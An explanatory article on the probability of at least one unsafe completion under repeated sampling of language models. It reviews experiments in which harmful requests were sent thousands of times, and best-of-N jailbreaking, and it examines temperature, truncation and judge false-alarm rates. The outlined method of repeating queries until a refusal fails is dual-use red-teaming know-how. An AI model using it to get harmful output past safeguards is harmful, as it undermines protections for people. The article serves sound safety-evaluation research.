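# Repeated sampling and the chance of at least one unsafe completion: the 1-(1-p)^N argument and its limits

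## What does the 1-(1-p)^N argument say?

The 1-(1-p)^N argument applies elementary probability to the safety of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a model usually refuses a certain harmful request but answers it on a small fraction p of tries. If somebody makes N tries, no try affects another, and p stays the same, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 1-(1-p)^N. For any p above zero, this chance approaches 1 as N grows.

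If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of giving a harmful answer each time it is asked, a person who asks once is very unlikely to get one, but a script that asks 7,000 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one. N can also be large when nobody is attacking the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries a day.

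### Why one prompt can get many answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%. Two runs on the same prompt can differ as early as the first token, and they tend to diverge further after that because the model computes each new probability from all the text so far. A completion is one full answer to a prompt, and each sampled completion is a draw.

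A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model outputs a score for each token, and the software divides those scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, "all" has a probability of 44% at temperature 1, 59% at temperature 0.5 and 95% at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, the four words each have a probability between 23% and 27%.

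The probability of "that", the least likely of the four, falls from 8% at temperature 1 to a printed 0 at temperature 0.1. The 0 is rounded from about 4 in 100 million, calculated from the scores in the example. Converting scores to probabilities never gives exactly zero at any temperature above zero, which is one reason to suspect that a model's chance of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero.

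Some decoding methods can make p exactly 0. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so in principle a prompt has one fixed answer, p is either 0 or 1, and asking again changes nothing. Truncation, one of the sampling strategies covered in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), removes the least probable tokens before the random pick, so any completion that needs one of them becomes impossible. Still, most people who use these models sample at random. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Ollama, a program for running models, has a default temperature of 0.8, according to Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

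### Where p comes from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In instruction tuning, it trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. The last stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money. The accepted answer says that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts with advice about fake expense reports. Training makes answers like the accepted one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. A model that has had this further training to refuse harmful requests is called safety-tuned.

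Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, hold that safety tuning typically makes unsafe behaviour less likely without eliminating it, and move directly from that claim to the formula 1-(1-p)^N. The claim is empirical and could be true of one model and request but false of another.

To check it, a judge, which may be a person or a program, has to label completions as safe or unsafe. A crude judge may search for keywords and count every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. Other judges are language models. Angell and colleagues use one that grades each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the same answers would have produced at least as many unsafe completions.

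The per-sample rate p is the probability that one completion, drawn for a given prompt and settings, is unsafe, meaning that the judge classes it as harmful. In principle, one could compute p exactly by multiplying together the token probabilities along each possible unsafe completion and adding up the results. There are far too many such completions to list, so researchers estimate p by other means, most simply by drawing many completions and counting the fraction that are unsafe. The value of p depends on the model, prompt, settings and judge, so "the model's p" is imprecise unless the other three are specified.

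### The derivation

The chance of at least one unsafe completion is much easier to compute by starting from the only other case, in which all N completions are safe. Computing it directly means adding the chance of exactly one unsafe completion, of exactly two, and so on up to N.

1. A single draw is safe with probability 1-p.
2. If the draws are independent, the probability that all N are safe is the product of N such factors, (1-p)^N.
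3. Either all N draws are safe or at least one is unsafe, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The at-least-one probability is therefore 1-(1-p)^N.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, go through the same steps for models attempting mathematics problems and apply the result to attempts at breaking a model's safeguards. The arithmetic is the same whether a "success" is a correct solution or a harmful answer. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), and 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time.

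The steps rest on three premises. The first is that p is above zero; if p is zero, the formula gives zero for every N. The second is that p is constant, which in practice means using the same prompt, model, settings and judge for every draw. The third is that the draws are independent, meaning that once the prompt and settings are fixed, the results of earlier draws give no information about the next one. Independence is a natural assumption when each draw starts afresh from the same prompt with new random numbers. It is less natural when, for example, a user regenerates an answer in ChatGPT, where the outcome may depend on the previous answers, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*.

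The premises alone imply that the chance of at least one unsafe completion approaches 1 as N grows. Each extra draw multiplies the chance of no unsafe completions by 1-p, and repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number below 1 brings the result toward zero. At p = 0.01% the factor is 0.9999, so one draw barely lowers the chance. But after 10,000 draws the chance of no unsafe completions is 37%, and after 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000.

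The table gives the at-least-one probability for three rates and three numbers of draws.

| Per-sample rate p | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |
| one in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

The entries repeat along the diagonals because, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product Np. If p is cut by a factor of 100, somebody who makes 100 times as many draws has about the same chance of getting at least one unsafe completion as before. The recurring 63% appears when N equals 1/p and p is small, because (1-p)^(1/p) is then close to 1/e, or 36.8%, where e is about 2.718.

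### The shortcut Np

People often approximate the formula by multiplying N by p. When p is one in a million, 10,000 draws give Np = 1%, close to the exact 0.995%. The approximation works when Np is small because the chance of two or more unsafe completions is negligible, and it becomes less accurate as that chance grows. Its relative error is roughly Np/2, so at Np = 0.1 it is about 5% too high (the exact probability is 9.5%). At Np = 0.5 the exact probability is 39%, and at Np = 1 it is 63%, while the approximation gives 100%. At Np = 2 the approximation gives an impossible probability of 200%.

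A reasonable rule is to use Np when Np is below about 0.1 and the full formula otherwise. When p is small but Np is not, 1-e^(-Np) approximates the full formula very closely at any N.

Np is also an upper bound on the probability of at least one unsafe completion, even if the draws are not independent, as long as each has rate p. The bound can therefore be used to find a rate that guarantees a chosen level of safety. For example, a rate of one in 100 million guarantees that the chance of any unsafe completion in a million draws is at most 1%.

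### When the rates differ

If the draws are independent but have different rates, step 2 still works. The factors are just no longer equal. Writing p_i for the rate of draw i, the at-least-one probability is

1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)...(1-p_N),

or 1 minus the product of all the (1-p_i). With equal rates it reduces to the familiar form. Schaeffer and colleagues pass through this product on the way to their version for identical attempts.

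This is the version to use for a deployed model, where N counts requests from many people with many different prompts. A few bad prompts can account for nearly all the risk in a large body of traffic. For example, if 990 of 1,000 draws have a rate of one in a million and the other ten have a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe completion is 9.7%. The ten risky draws alone would give 9.6%.

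Tests of safeguards usually report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@N averages the probability of at least one success over all the requests. Because p varies between requests, ASR@N grows more slowly with N than 1-(1-p)^N would at the average p.

### How long until the first unsafe completion?

The formula can also run in reverse. To find how many draws give a chance q of at least one unsafe completion, set 1-(1-p)^N equal to q and take logarithms:

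N = ln(1-q) / ln(1-p).

At p = 0.01%, it takes 6,932 draws to reach a 50% chance of at least one unsafe completion and 29,956 to reach 95%. For small p, the number of draws needed is about 0.69/p for 50%, 3/p for 95% and 4.6/p for 99%. Going from 50% to 99% takes less than seven times as many draws, which is not much of an obstacle if draws are easy to make.

Davidov and colleagues ask instead how many draws it takes to get the first unsafe completion, and call this number the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*. Under the three premises, it follows a geometric distribution. The probability that the first unsafe completion comes at draw k is (1-p)^(k-1) times p, because the k-1 draws before it must all be safe.

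The mean wait for an unsafe completion, m, is 1/p draws. The wait always includes the first draw. With probability 1-p that draw is safe, and m more draws are then needed on average. So m = 1 + (1-p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

At p = 0.01%, the mean wait for the first failure is thus 10,000 draws, but the wait varies widely. The first failure has about a 50% chance of coming within 6,932 draws, a 5% chance of coming within 513, and a 5% chance of taking more than 29,955. The mean is well above the median because a few very long waits pull it up.

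"Starts again from scratch" is meant literally. If p really is 0.01%, then after 5,000 refusals in a row the chance of an unsafe completion in the next 10,000 draws is still 63%, exactly as it was at the beginning. Refusals do not wear the model down, and they do not show that it has settled into refusing either. (A tester who does not know p is in a different position. For that tester, a long run of refusals is evidence that p is low.)

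### The expected number is a different quantity

The expected number of unsafe completions in N draws is Np, the average count over many repetitions of the same N draws. It is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one unsafe completion, which is 1-(1-p)^N. The two are nearly equal when Np is small, which is the shortcut above, but they differ more as Np grows.

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe completion, the expected number of unsafe completions is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. The two figures differ because there can be more than one unsafe completion. The chance of none is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. The cases with two or more offset those with none, so the average is 1.

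In a footnote, Angell and colleagues confuse the average number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. They consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, and conclude that it would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. This is correct for the average count, but they support it with the at-least-one formula, which they approximate as Np and hence as 1. That approximation is inaccurate at Np = 1, where the formula gives 63%. If the rate were exactly one in a million, about 134 days in a year would pass with no harmful output.

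The error barely weakens their larger point, since the chance of at least one harmful output over a week of such traffic is 99.9%. It does matter when estimating the risk from a single day of traffic, or from a single attacker with a limited budget.

The right quantity to use depends on the harm. If one unsafe completion is enough to do the damage, as when an attacker needs a working set of instructions only once, it is the at-least-one probability. The expected number of unsafe completions is more informative when the harm adds up from case to case, as with insulting replies to users. At p = 1%, going from 10,000 draws to a million raises the expected number from 100 to 10,000, while the at-least-one probability stays at almost exactly 1.

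The expected number of unsafe completions is Np whether or not the draws are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one assumes independence. If a faulty system samples one answer and returns copies of it for all million queries, and the rate of unsafe answers is one in a million, the expected number is still 1, because there is a one-in-a-million chance that all million completions are unsafe. But the chance of at least one is only one in a million, compared with the 63% that the formula gives for independent draws.

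The formula is a theorem. If p is constant and above zero and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe completion in N draws is 1-(1-p)^N. The faulty system therefore doesn't refute the formula, and no experiment on a language model could. Anyone who doubts the conclusion for a given system has to dispute one of the premises or the judge's labels used to estimate p.

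## Do safety-tuned models ever answer requests they usually refuse?

The argument's first premise is that p is above zero. The better evidence for this comes from researchers who put the same harmful requests to models many times and counted the unsafe completions. There is also a mathematical reason to think that p is hardly ever exactly zero, but it proves very little.

### Why almost any answer is possible

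The last step of a language model's calculation, the *softmax*, turns the scores of all the tokens into probabilities. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula. If token i has score s_i and the vocabulary has v tokens, the probability of token i is

exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_v)).

An exponential is positive however low the score, so every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of positive numbers is positive. A model that samples from the full softmax output can therefore produce any text that fits within its length limit, whatever its training. (Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, so even this is not quite true of real software.)

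But a positive probability can be too small to matter. A model that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce any particular 50-token answer with probability 10^-250. If p were 10^-30, a billion draws a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of producing an unsafe completion. If p were 1 in 100, a hundred draws would probably produce one. The softmax argument shows only that p is positive, which is true in both cases. The claim that needs testing is that p is large enough to matter at a number of draws that somebody might actually make.

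Estimated rates vary widely between models. Using a statistical method for rare events, Angell and colleagues estimated p for a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Their estimate was about 1.4 in 10 million for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4. At those rates, an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer takes about 5 million draws from Llama-3.1-8B and about 140 billion from Phi-4.

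### How decoding settings can make p exactly zero

Much of the software that runs language models samples from only part of the token list. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines *top-p* sampling as keeping the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. (That threshold is the p in "top-p" and is unrelated to the per-sample rate p.) Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and scale up the rest.

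The tokens that top-p removes need not be very improbable. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns "is" a probability of 96% after "My name". With a threshold of 95%, top-p keeps only "is", so "was" can never appear. Similarly, if a model puts 96% on the first token of a refusal, the same threshold removes every other opening. An unsafe completion would then have to begin like a refusal and change course later. If truncation also blocks every way of doing that, p is exactly zero.

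Common default settings truncate quite heavily. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64 for Google's Gemma 4. Truncation could make p zero for many requests that a model refuses with confidence, but the same researchers' experiments with these settings (below) show that it does not do so for all of them.

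Greedy decoding, the extreme case of truncation, can still give different answers from run to run in real software. The software usually processes many prompts together, and the mix of prompts affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the sums round. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical from one run to the next, and that the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

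So p can be strictly between 0 and 1 even under greedy decoding, at least for requests where refusing and answering are almost equally likely. Where refusal is much more likely at every step, rounding doesn't change the output and p is zero.

### Asking 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested whether models ever answer requests they usually refuse, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for safeguards. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The researchers sent each request 10,000 times to each of five open models (models whose weights anyone can download) at temperature 1.0, producing more than 15 million completions. They used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For comparison, they also generated one greedy answer to each request.

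The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single harmful answer shows that p is above zero for that request if the judge graded it correctly, but a judge that grades 10,000 answers has 10,000 chances to make a mistake. Some of the answers graded as harmful are also fairly mild. One that passed the threshold warned that making a fake ID is illegal and then gave the general steps "for educational purposes".

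The first column uses greedy decoding and the second samples at temperature 1.0, so the gap between them reflects both the change in decoding method and the larger N. Comparing one draw at temperature 1.0 with 10,000 draws at the same temperature would isolate the effect of N. The larger N probably explains most of the gap, because other tests (below) find that average rates of unsafe answers change little, or even fall, from temperature 0 to temperature 1.

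Angell and colleagues report that repeated sampling multiplied the number of requests with a harmful answer by 6 to 60, but these multiples are less reliable. The 60-fold increase was for Olmo-3-7B, whose greedy baseline of 0.3% was one request out of 313, so one more harmful greedy answer would have halved the multiple.

In 10,000 draws, 26% of requests never got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, 73% never got one from Phi-4, and 82% never got one from Olmo-3-7B. This does not show that p is zero for those requests, because a request with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer would almost always get none in 10,000 draws. But even Llama-3.2-1B did not give a harmful answer to every request, though it came close. The results at 10,000 draws therefore do not prove, for any of the five models, the strong claim that anybody can get a harmful answer to any request by asking often enough.

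The number of draws also affected which model looked safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 draws per request the order reversed. This can happen when one model has fairly high rates of harmful answers on a few requests and the other has very low rates on many. Suppose model A has a rate of 1% on a fifth of the requests and zero on the rest, while model B has a rate of 0.01% on four fifths of them and zero on the rest. After 100 draws per request, A has answered about 13% of the requests at least once and B about 0.8%. After 10,000 draws, A is at its maximum of 20% and B is at 51%. B would look safer in a test with few draws, and it is safer when a user asks only once, but an attacker who automates thousands of draws would get harmful answers to more requests from B.

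People as well as automated judges have found unsafe answers in this kind of test. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers at temperature 0.8 to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests. Inspecting the answers by hand, they found at least one successful answer for about 42% of the requests. With their automated judges, the share ranged from 50% to 100%.

### Models that change their minds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, used far fewer draws on a larger set of requests. He gave 876 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A seed initializes the random number generator, so a new seed gives a new draw. Larsen turned off top-k and top-p so that no tokens were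 excluded. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then classified the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance.

Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. This flip rate measures inconsistency and only loosely reflects how often refusals fail, because many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as compliance lowered the average to 17.8%.

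A model that usually complies can also occasionally refuse. Requests for copyrighted text, 112 of the 876, were by far the least stable. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, 89% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, and their compliance rate was 46%. By comparison, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Much of the inconsistency is therefore about whether reciting a copyrighted passage counts as harmful, which is different from a model helping with a weapon once in 10,000 attempts.

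Larsen also estimated how many queries an attacker would need, on average, to get full compliance. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance (13% of the total), the median estimate was two queries. The design more or less guarantees a short wait, which helps explain why this result looks much worse than those from Angell and colleagues. With 20 draws, the lowest observable rate above zero is 1 in 20, so a request with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 would almost always show no compliance and drop out of the calculation.

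The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. For some requests that models usually refuse, a handful of samples is enough to show how often they answer, but for a much larger number it takes thousands.

### Stress tests

Engineers test a component's reliability by running it repeatedly under harsh conditions and counting failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this method to language models. Broadwater gave 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model received each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

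In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B had similar safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, the judge labeled 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's harmful. Broadwater's headline failure rates are higher, at 19.5% and 7.8%, because they also include gibberish and answers that avoid a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. The narrower count of harmful answers is the relevant one for the 1-(1-p)^N argument.

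These are averages over prompts, and an average of 5.4% can arise in two very different ways. Every prompt might fail 5.4% of the time, or 5.4% of the prompts might fail every time and the rest never. Repetition is dangerous only in the first case. In the second, an attacker learns everything from the first try. A companion paper on the tests, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes a mixture of the two. When models gave three answers per prompt, a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times. With more draws, other prompts turned out to alternate between refusal and compliance under identical settings, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 draws. (The companion paper gives the number of prompts as about 225, which does not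 match the 90 in the first.)

### Does a higher temperature make p larger?

A higher temperature could raise p for a request that a model usually refuses, because it makes draws more likely to stray from the refusal. But it also makes those draws more likely to be useless gibberish, and it leads to more refusals of requests that the model usually answers. Both of these effects tend to lower p.

The evidence at ordinary temperatures is mixed. In Larsen's tests, the average share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. But the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help.

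In Broadwater's preliminary test of Gemma, the failure rate rose modestly, from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. The comparison of all four models does not support the companion paper's claim that this is a general pattern. Three models' failure rates stayed roughly flat between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of that model's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the drop may reflect fewer broken answers more than fewer harmful ones.

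Howard and colleagues gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and kept the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten answers to each of these prompts at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. After filtering out gibberish, they counted the prompts with at least one answer that was not a refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
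|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The share of prompts that a model answers at least once in ten draws rises with temperature for every model. These figures are best read as upper limits on the share that get a harmful answer, because an answer may be harmless, and some of the prompts were harmless questions that the models had refused needlessly.

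All seven models ran with truncation, so truncation alone does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing a request it usually refuses. Truncation does affect coherence. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p setting at temperature 2.0, a detector flagged 99.97% of the answers as gibberish, so Howard and colleagues had to switch that model to another truncation method to get readable text.

Sampling also changes the wording of a refusal much more easily than it removes the refusal. On one of the benchmarks, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, 43% of its draws on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but 93% of draws were still coherent refusals, so most of the draws that departed still refused in other words.

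Howard and colleagues also tried to force p to zero. Their method begins an answer with greedy decoding, returns it if it is a refusal, and otherwise starts again with normal sampling. A request that the method detects as refused therefore gets essentially the same refusal every time. At temperature 2.0, this cut the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten draws to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The method does not prevent harmful answers to requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

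### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, probably far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The experiments show that safety tuning can leave p large enough to observe for many requests. This was true of models from several developers with different training methods. Larger models also generate text by sampling from a softmax, so anyone who thinks a particular large model has a p of exactly zero needs a reason specific to that model, such as its truncation settings or a filter on its output.

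The rates do not carry over to other models, and size does not reliably predict them, even among small models. The smallest model that Angell and colleagues tested did worst by a wide margin, but of two models of about the same size, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, one gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests and the other to 64%. In the table above, Qwen3.8-27B has a higher share of non-refusals than Qwen3.5-9B at every temperature, and the middle-sized Gemma does worse than both the smaller and the larger one. Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as size.

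*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) provides some evidence from larger closed models. It tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on about 1,600 slightly altered versions of harmful prompts. Each model refused about 95% of them and fully complied with about 3.5%. Most of the original prompts got the same result in every version, and neither model ever complied, even partially, with a request for executable malware. But the test altered the prompts instead of repeating them, so it cannot separate differences in p between similar prompts from chance variation on a single prompt.

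The experiments also leave out much of what a commercial system may include. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that answer without first reasoning at length. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that had it. Reasoning might help a model recover from a bad start, or it might lead the model to comply, and these results do not show which is more common. Companies may also use filters to block harmful answers after the model produces them.

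The harm an unsafe answer can do also depends on the model's capability. A model with a billion parameters may answer a question about weapons and get most of it wrong, while a single answer from a far more capable model might be enough to cause harm. The larger model is therefore not necessarily safer even if its p is much lower, and measuring its p requires tests on that model.

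## How much of the measured risk could be mistakes by the judge?

Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as it does the model. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand looks very accurate when each request gets one answer. When each request gets 1,000 answers, the same judge will probably flag at least one safe answer per request.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

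To separate the judge's errors from the model's, suppose there is a trusted standard for what counts as unsafe, such as careful human review, and let p be the rate of unsafe completions by that standard. The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of unsafe completions that it flags. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of safe completions that it flags by mistake. A flag can come from an unsafe completion that the judge catches, with probability ps, or from a safe one that it mislabels, with probability (1-p)f. The judge therefore flags completions at the rate

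q = ps + (1-p)f.

If the judge's errors on different draws are independent, the measured probability of at least one unsafe completion is 1-(1-q)^N, the usual formula with q in place of p.

If a model is perfectly safe (p = 0) and the judge has a false positive rate of f = 0.1%, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 draws is 63%. A tester who trusts the judge would conclude that repeated sampling can draw unsafe completions from the model, although it produced none. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a judge with a 1% false positive rate wrongly counts 39.5% of requests as successes when each is tried 50 times.

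Now suppose p is 0.01% and the judge catches every unsafe completion. A million draws would yield about 100 unsafe completions and 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of flagged completions would be unsafe. The true chance of at least one unsafe completion in 1,000 draws is 9.5%, but the measured chance is 67%, barely above the 63% for the perfectly safe model.

| False positive rate f | Chance that a perfectly safe model gets a flag in 1,000 draws | Share of flagged completions that are unsafe, if p = 0.01% |
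|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 91% |

In principle, a tester can correct for the errors by solving for p, which gives p = (q-f)/(s-f). But this requires knowing f very precisely. If q is 0.11% and f is somewhere between 0.08% and 0.12%, p could be anything from zero to about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run the judge on about 30,000 safe answers without a false alarm.

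The calculation assumes that f is the same for every request, which is close to the worst case. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of safe completions on one request in a hundred and none on the others. Its average false positive rate is still 0.1%, but 99% of requests will never get a false alarm, however many draws the tester makes.

A language-model judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer in different runs, a problem that *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt, the answer and the verdict together as one random attempt, so the success rate it estimates is q, not p.

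### How often real judges are wrong

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) compared two automated judges with human labels. He sent 400 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, 10,000 times each, with slight random alterations. Both judges labeled all 4 million completions. Biroli then had 500 of the completions labeled by hand, blind, counting one as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in partial or degraded form. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the counts in this hand-labeled sample.

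| Judge | Completions flagged | Flagged completions that were harmful | False positive rate | Requests with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 3.9% | 400 of 400 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 0.06% | 395 of 400 |
| Both agree | 0.1% | 88% | 0.02% | 361 of 400 |

Even 0.06% is a high false positive rate at this number of draws. If the errors fell evenly on all requests, the HarmBench classifier would falsely flag at least one answer to 99.8% of them. Requiring both judges to agree would still leave false flags on about 81%. So the last column alone cannot show how many requests got a harmful answer. On average, each request had about 13 answers that both judges flagged, and most of those flags were right, so many of the 361 probably did get a harmful answer. A request with only one or two flags is much more doubtful.

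False alarms were most common on the requests the model was least likely to answer. On the 20 hardest requests, the reviewers labeled 97 completions that only Granite Guardian had flagged and found two harmful. A model eventually answers every request only if it answers the hardest ones, so a claim that it does can rest almost entirely on the judge's mistakes.

Biroli also tried to estimate Granite Guardian's false positive rate statistically, assuming it was the same for all requests. The estimate was about 0.3%, far below the 3.9% that the human labels imply. Because the judge's errors actually varied from request to request, the fit attributed most of them to differences in the model's behavior.

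These rates do not carry over to other experiments. The 10,000-draw test by Angell and colleagues relied on one automated judge, but its results limit how often that judge could have flagged a harmless answer. Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer for 17.9% of requests. Even if all those flags were mistakes, a uniform false positive rate could not be much above 0.002%, or one in 50,000. At that rate, about 68% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, whose measured figure was 74%, would still have received at least one harmful answer.

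However, the judge may have made more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer. On answers to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

That paper compared four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels and concluded that they did only slightly better than chance. The human labelers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded plain refusals, the easy cases to classify. The main comparison also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The result therefore means that the judges were poor at telling another judge's correct flags from its false alarms, not that they mislabel half of all answers. This makes adding a second judge a less promising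 way to correct the first.

Biroli's results are more encouraging. Adding the HarmBench classifier raised the share of Granite Guardian's flags that were correct from 14% to 88%. How much a second judge helps evidently depends on the first judge and on the answers being judged.

### Checking the flagged answers

The simplest safeguard is for people to read every flagged answer. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* for attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Typical false alarms only restated the request or were too short to be useful. Their method stopped at the first flagged answer that passed some automatic filters. If a reviewer then rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. For some models, this made the success rate appear to level off at large N.

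If there are too many flags to read, researchers can check a sample and correct the total. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 flagged answers. Flags were correct 59% of the time when the model had given a single greedy answer, and 54% of the time when the judge had flagged exactly one of many sampled answers. The researchers then estimated, for each request, the chance that at least one flag was correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, this correction lowered the success rates of five attack methods at 50 draws by only one to three percentage points, because most of the successful requests had several flagged answers.

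The correction works well if mistakes on the same request are independent. If 54% of flags are correct, the chance that five flags are all wrong is then 2%. But the correction can fail badly, as Biroli's hardest requests show. If 98% of the flags on a request are wrong, five flags will all be wrong about 90% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request, which is still better than stopping at the first, but a person has to read some of them.

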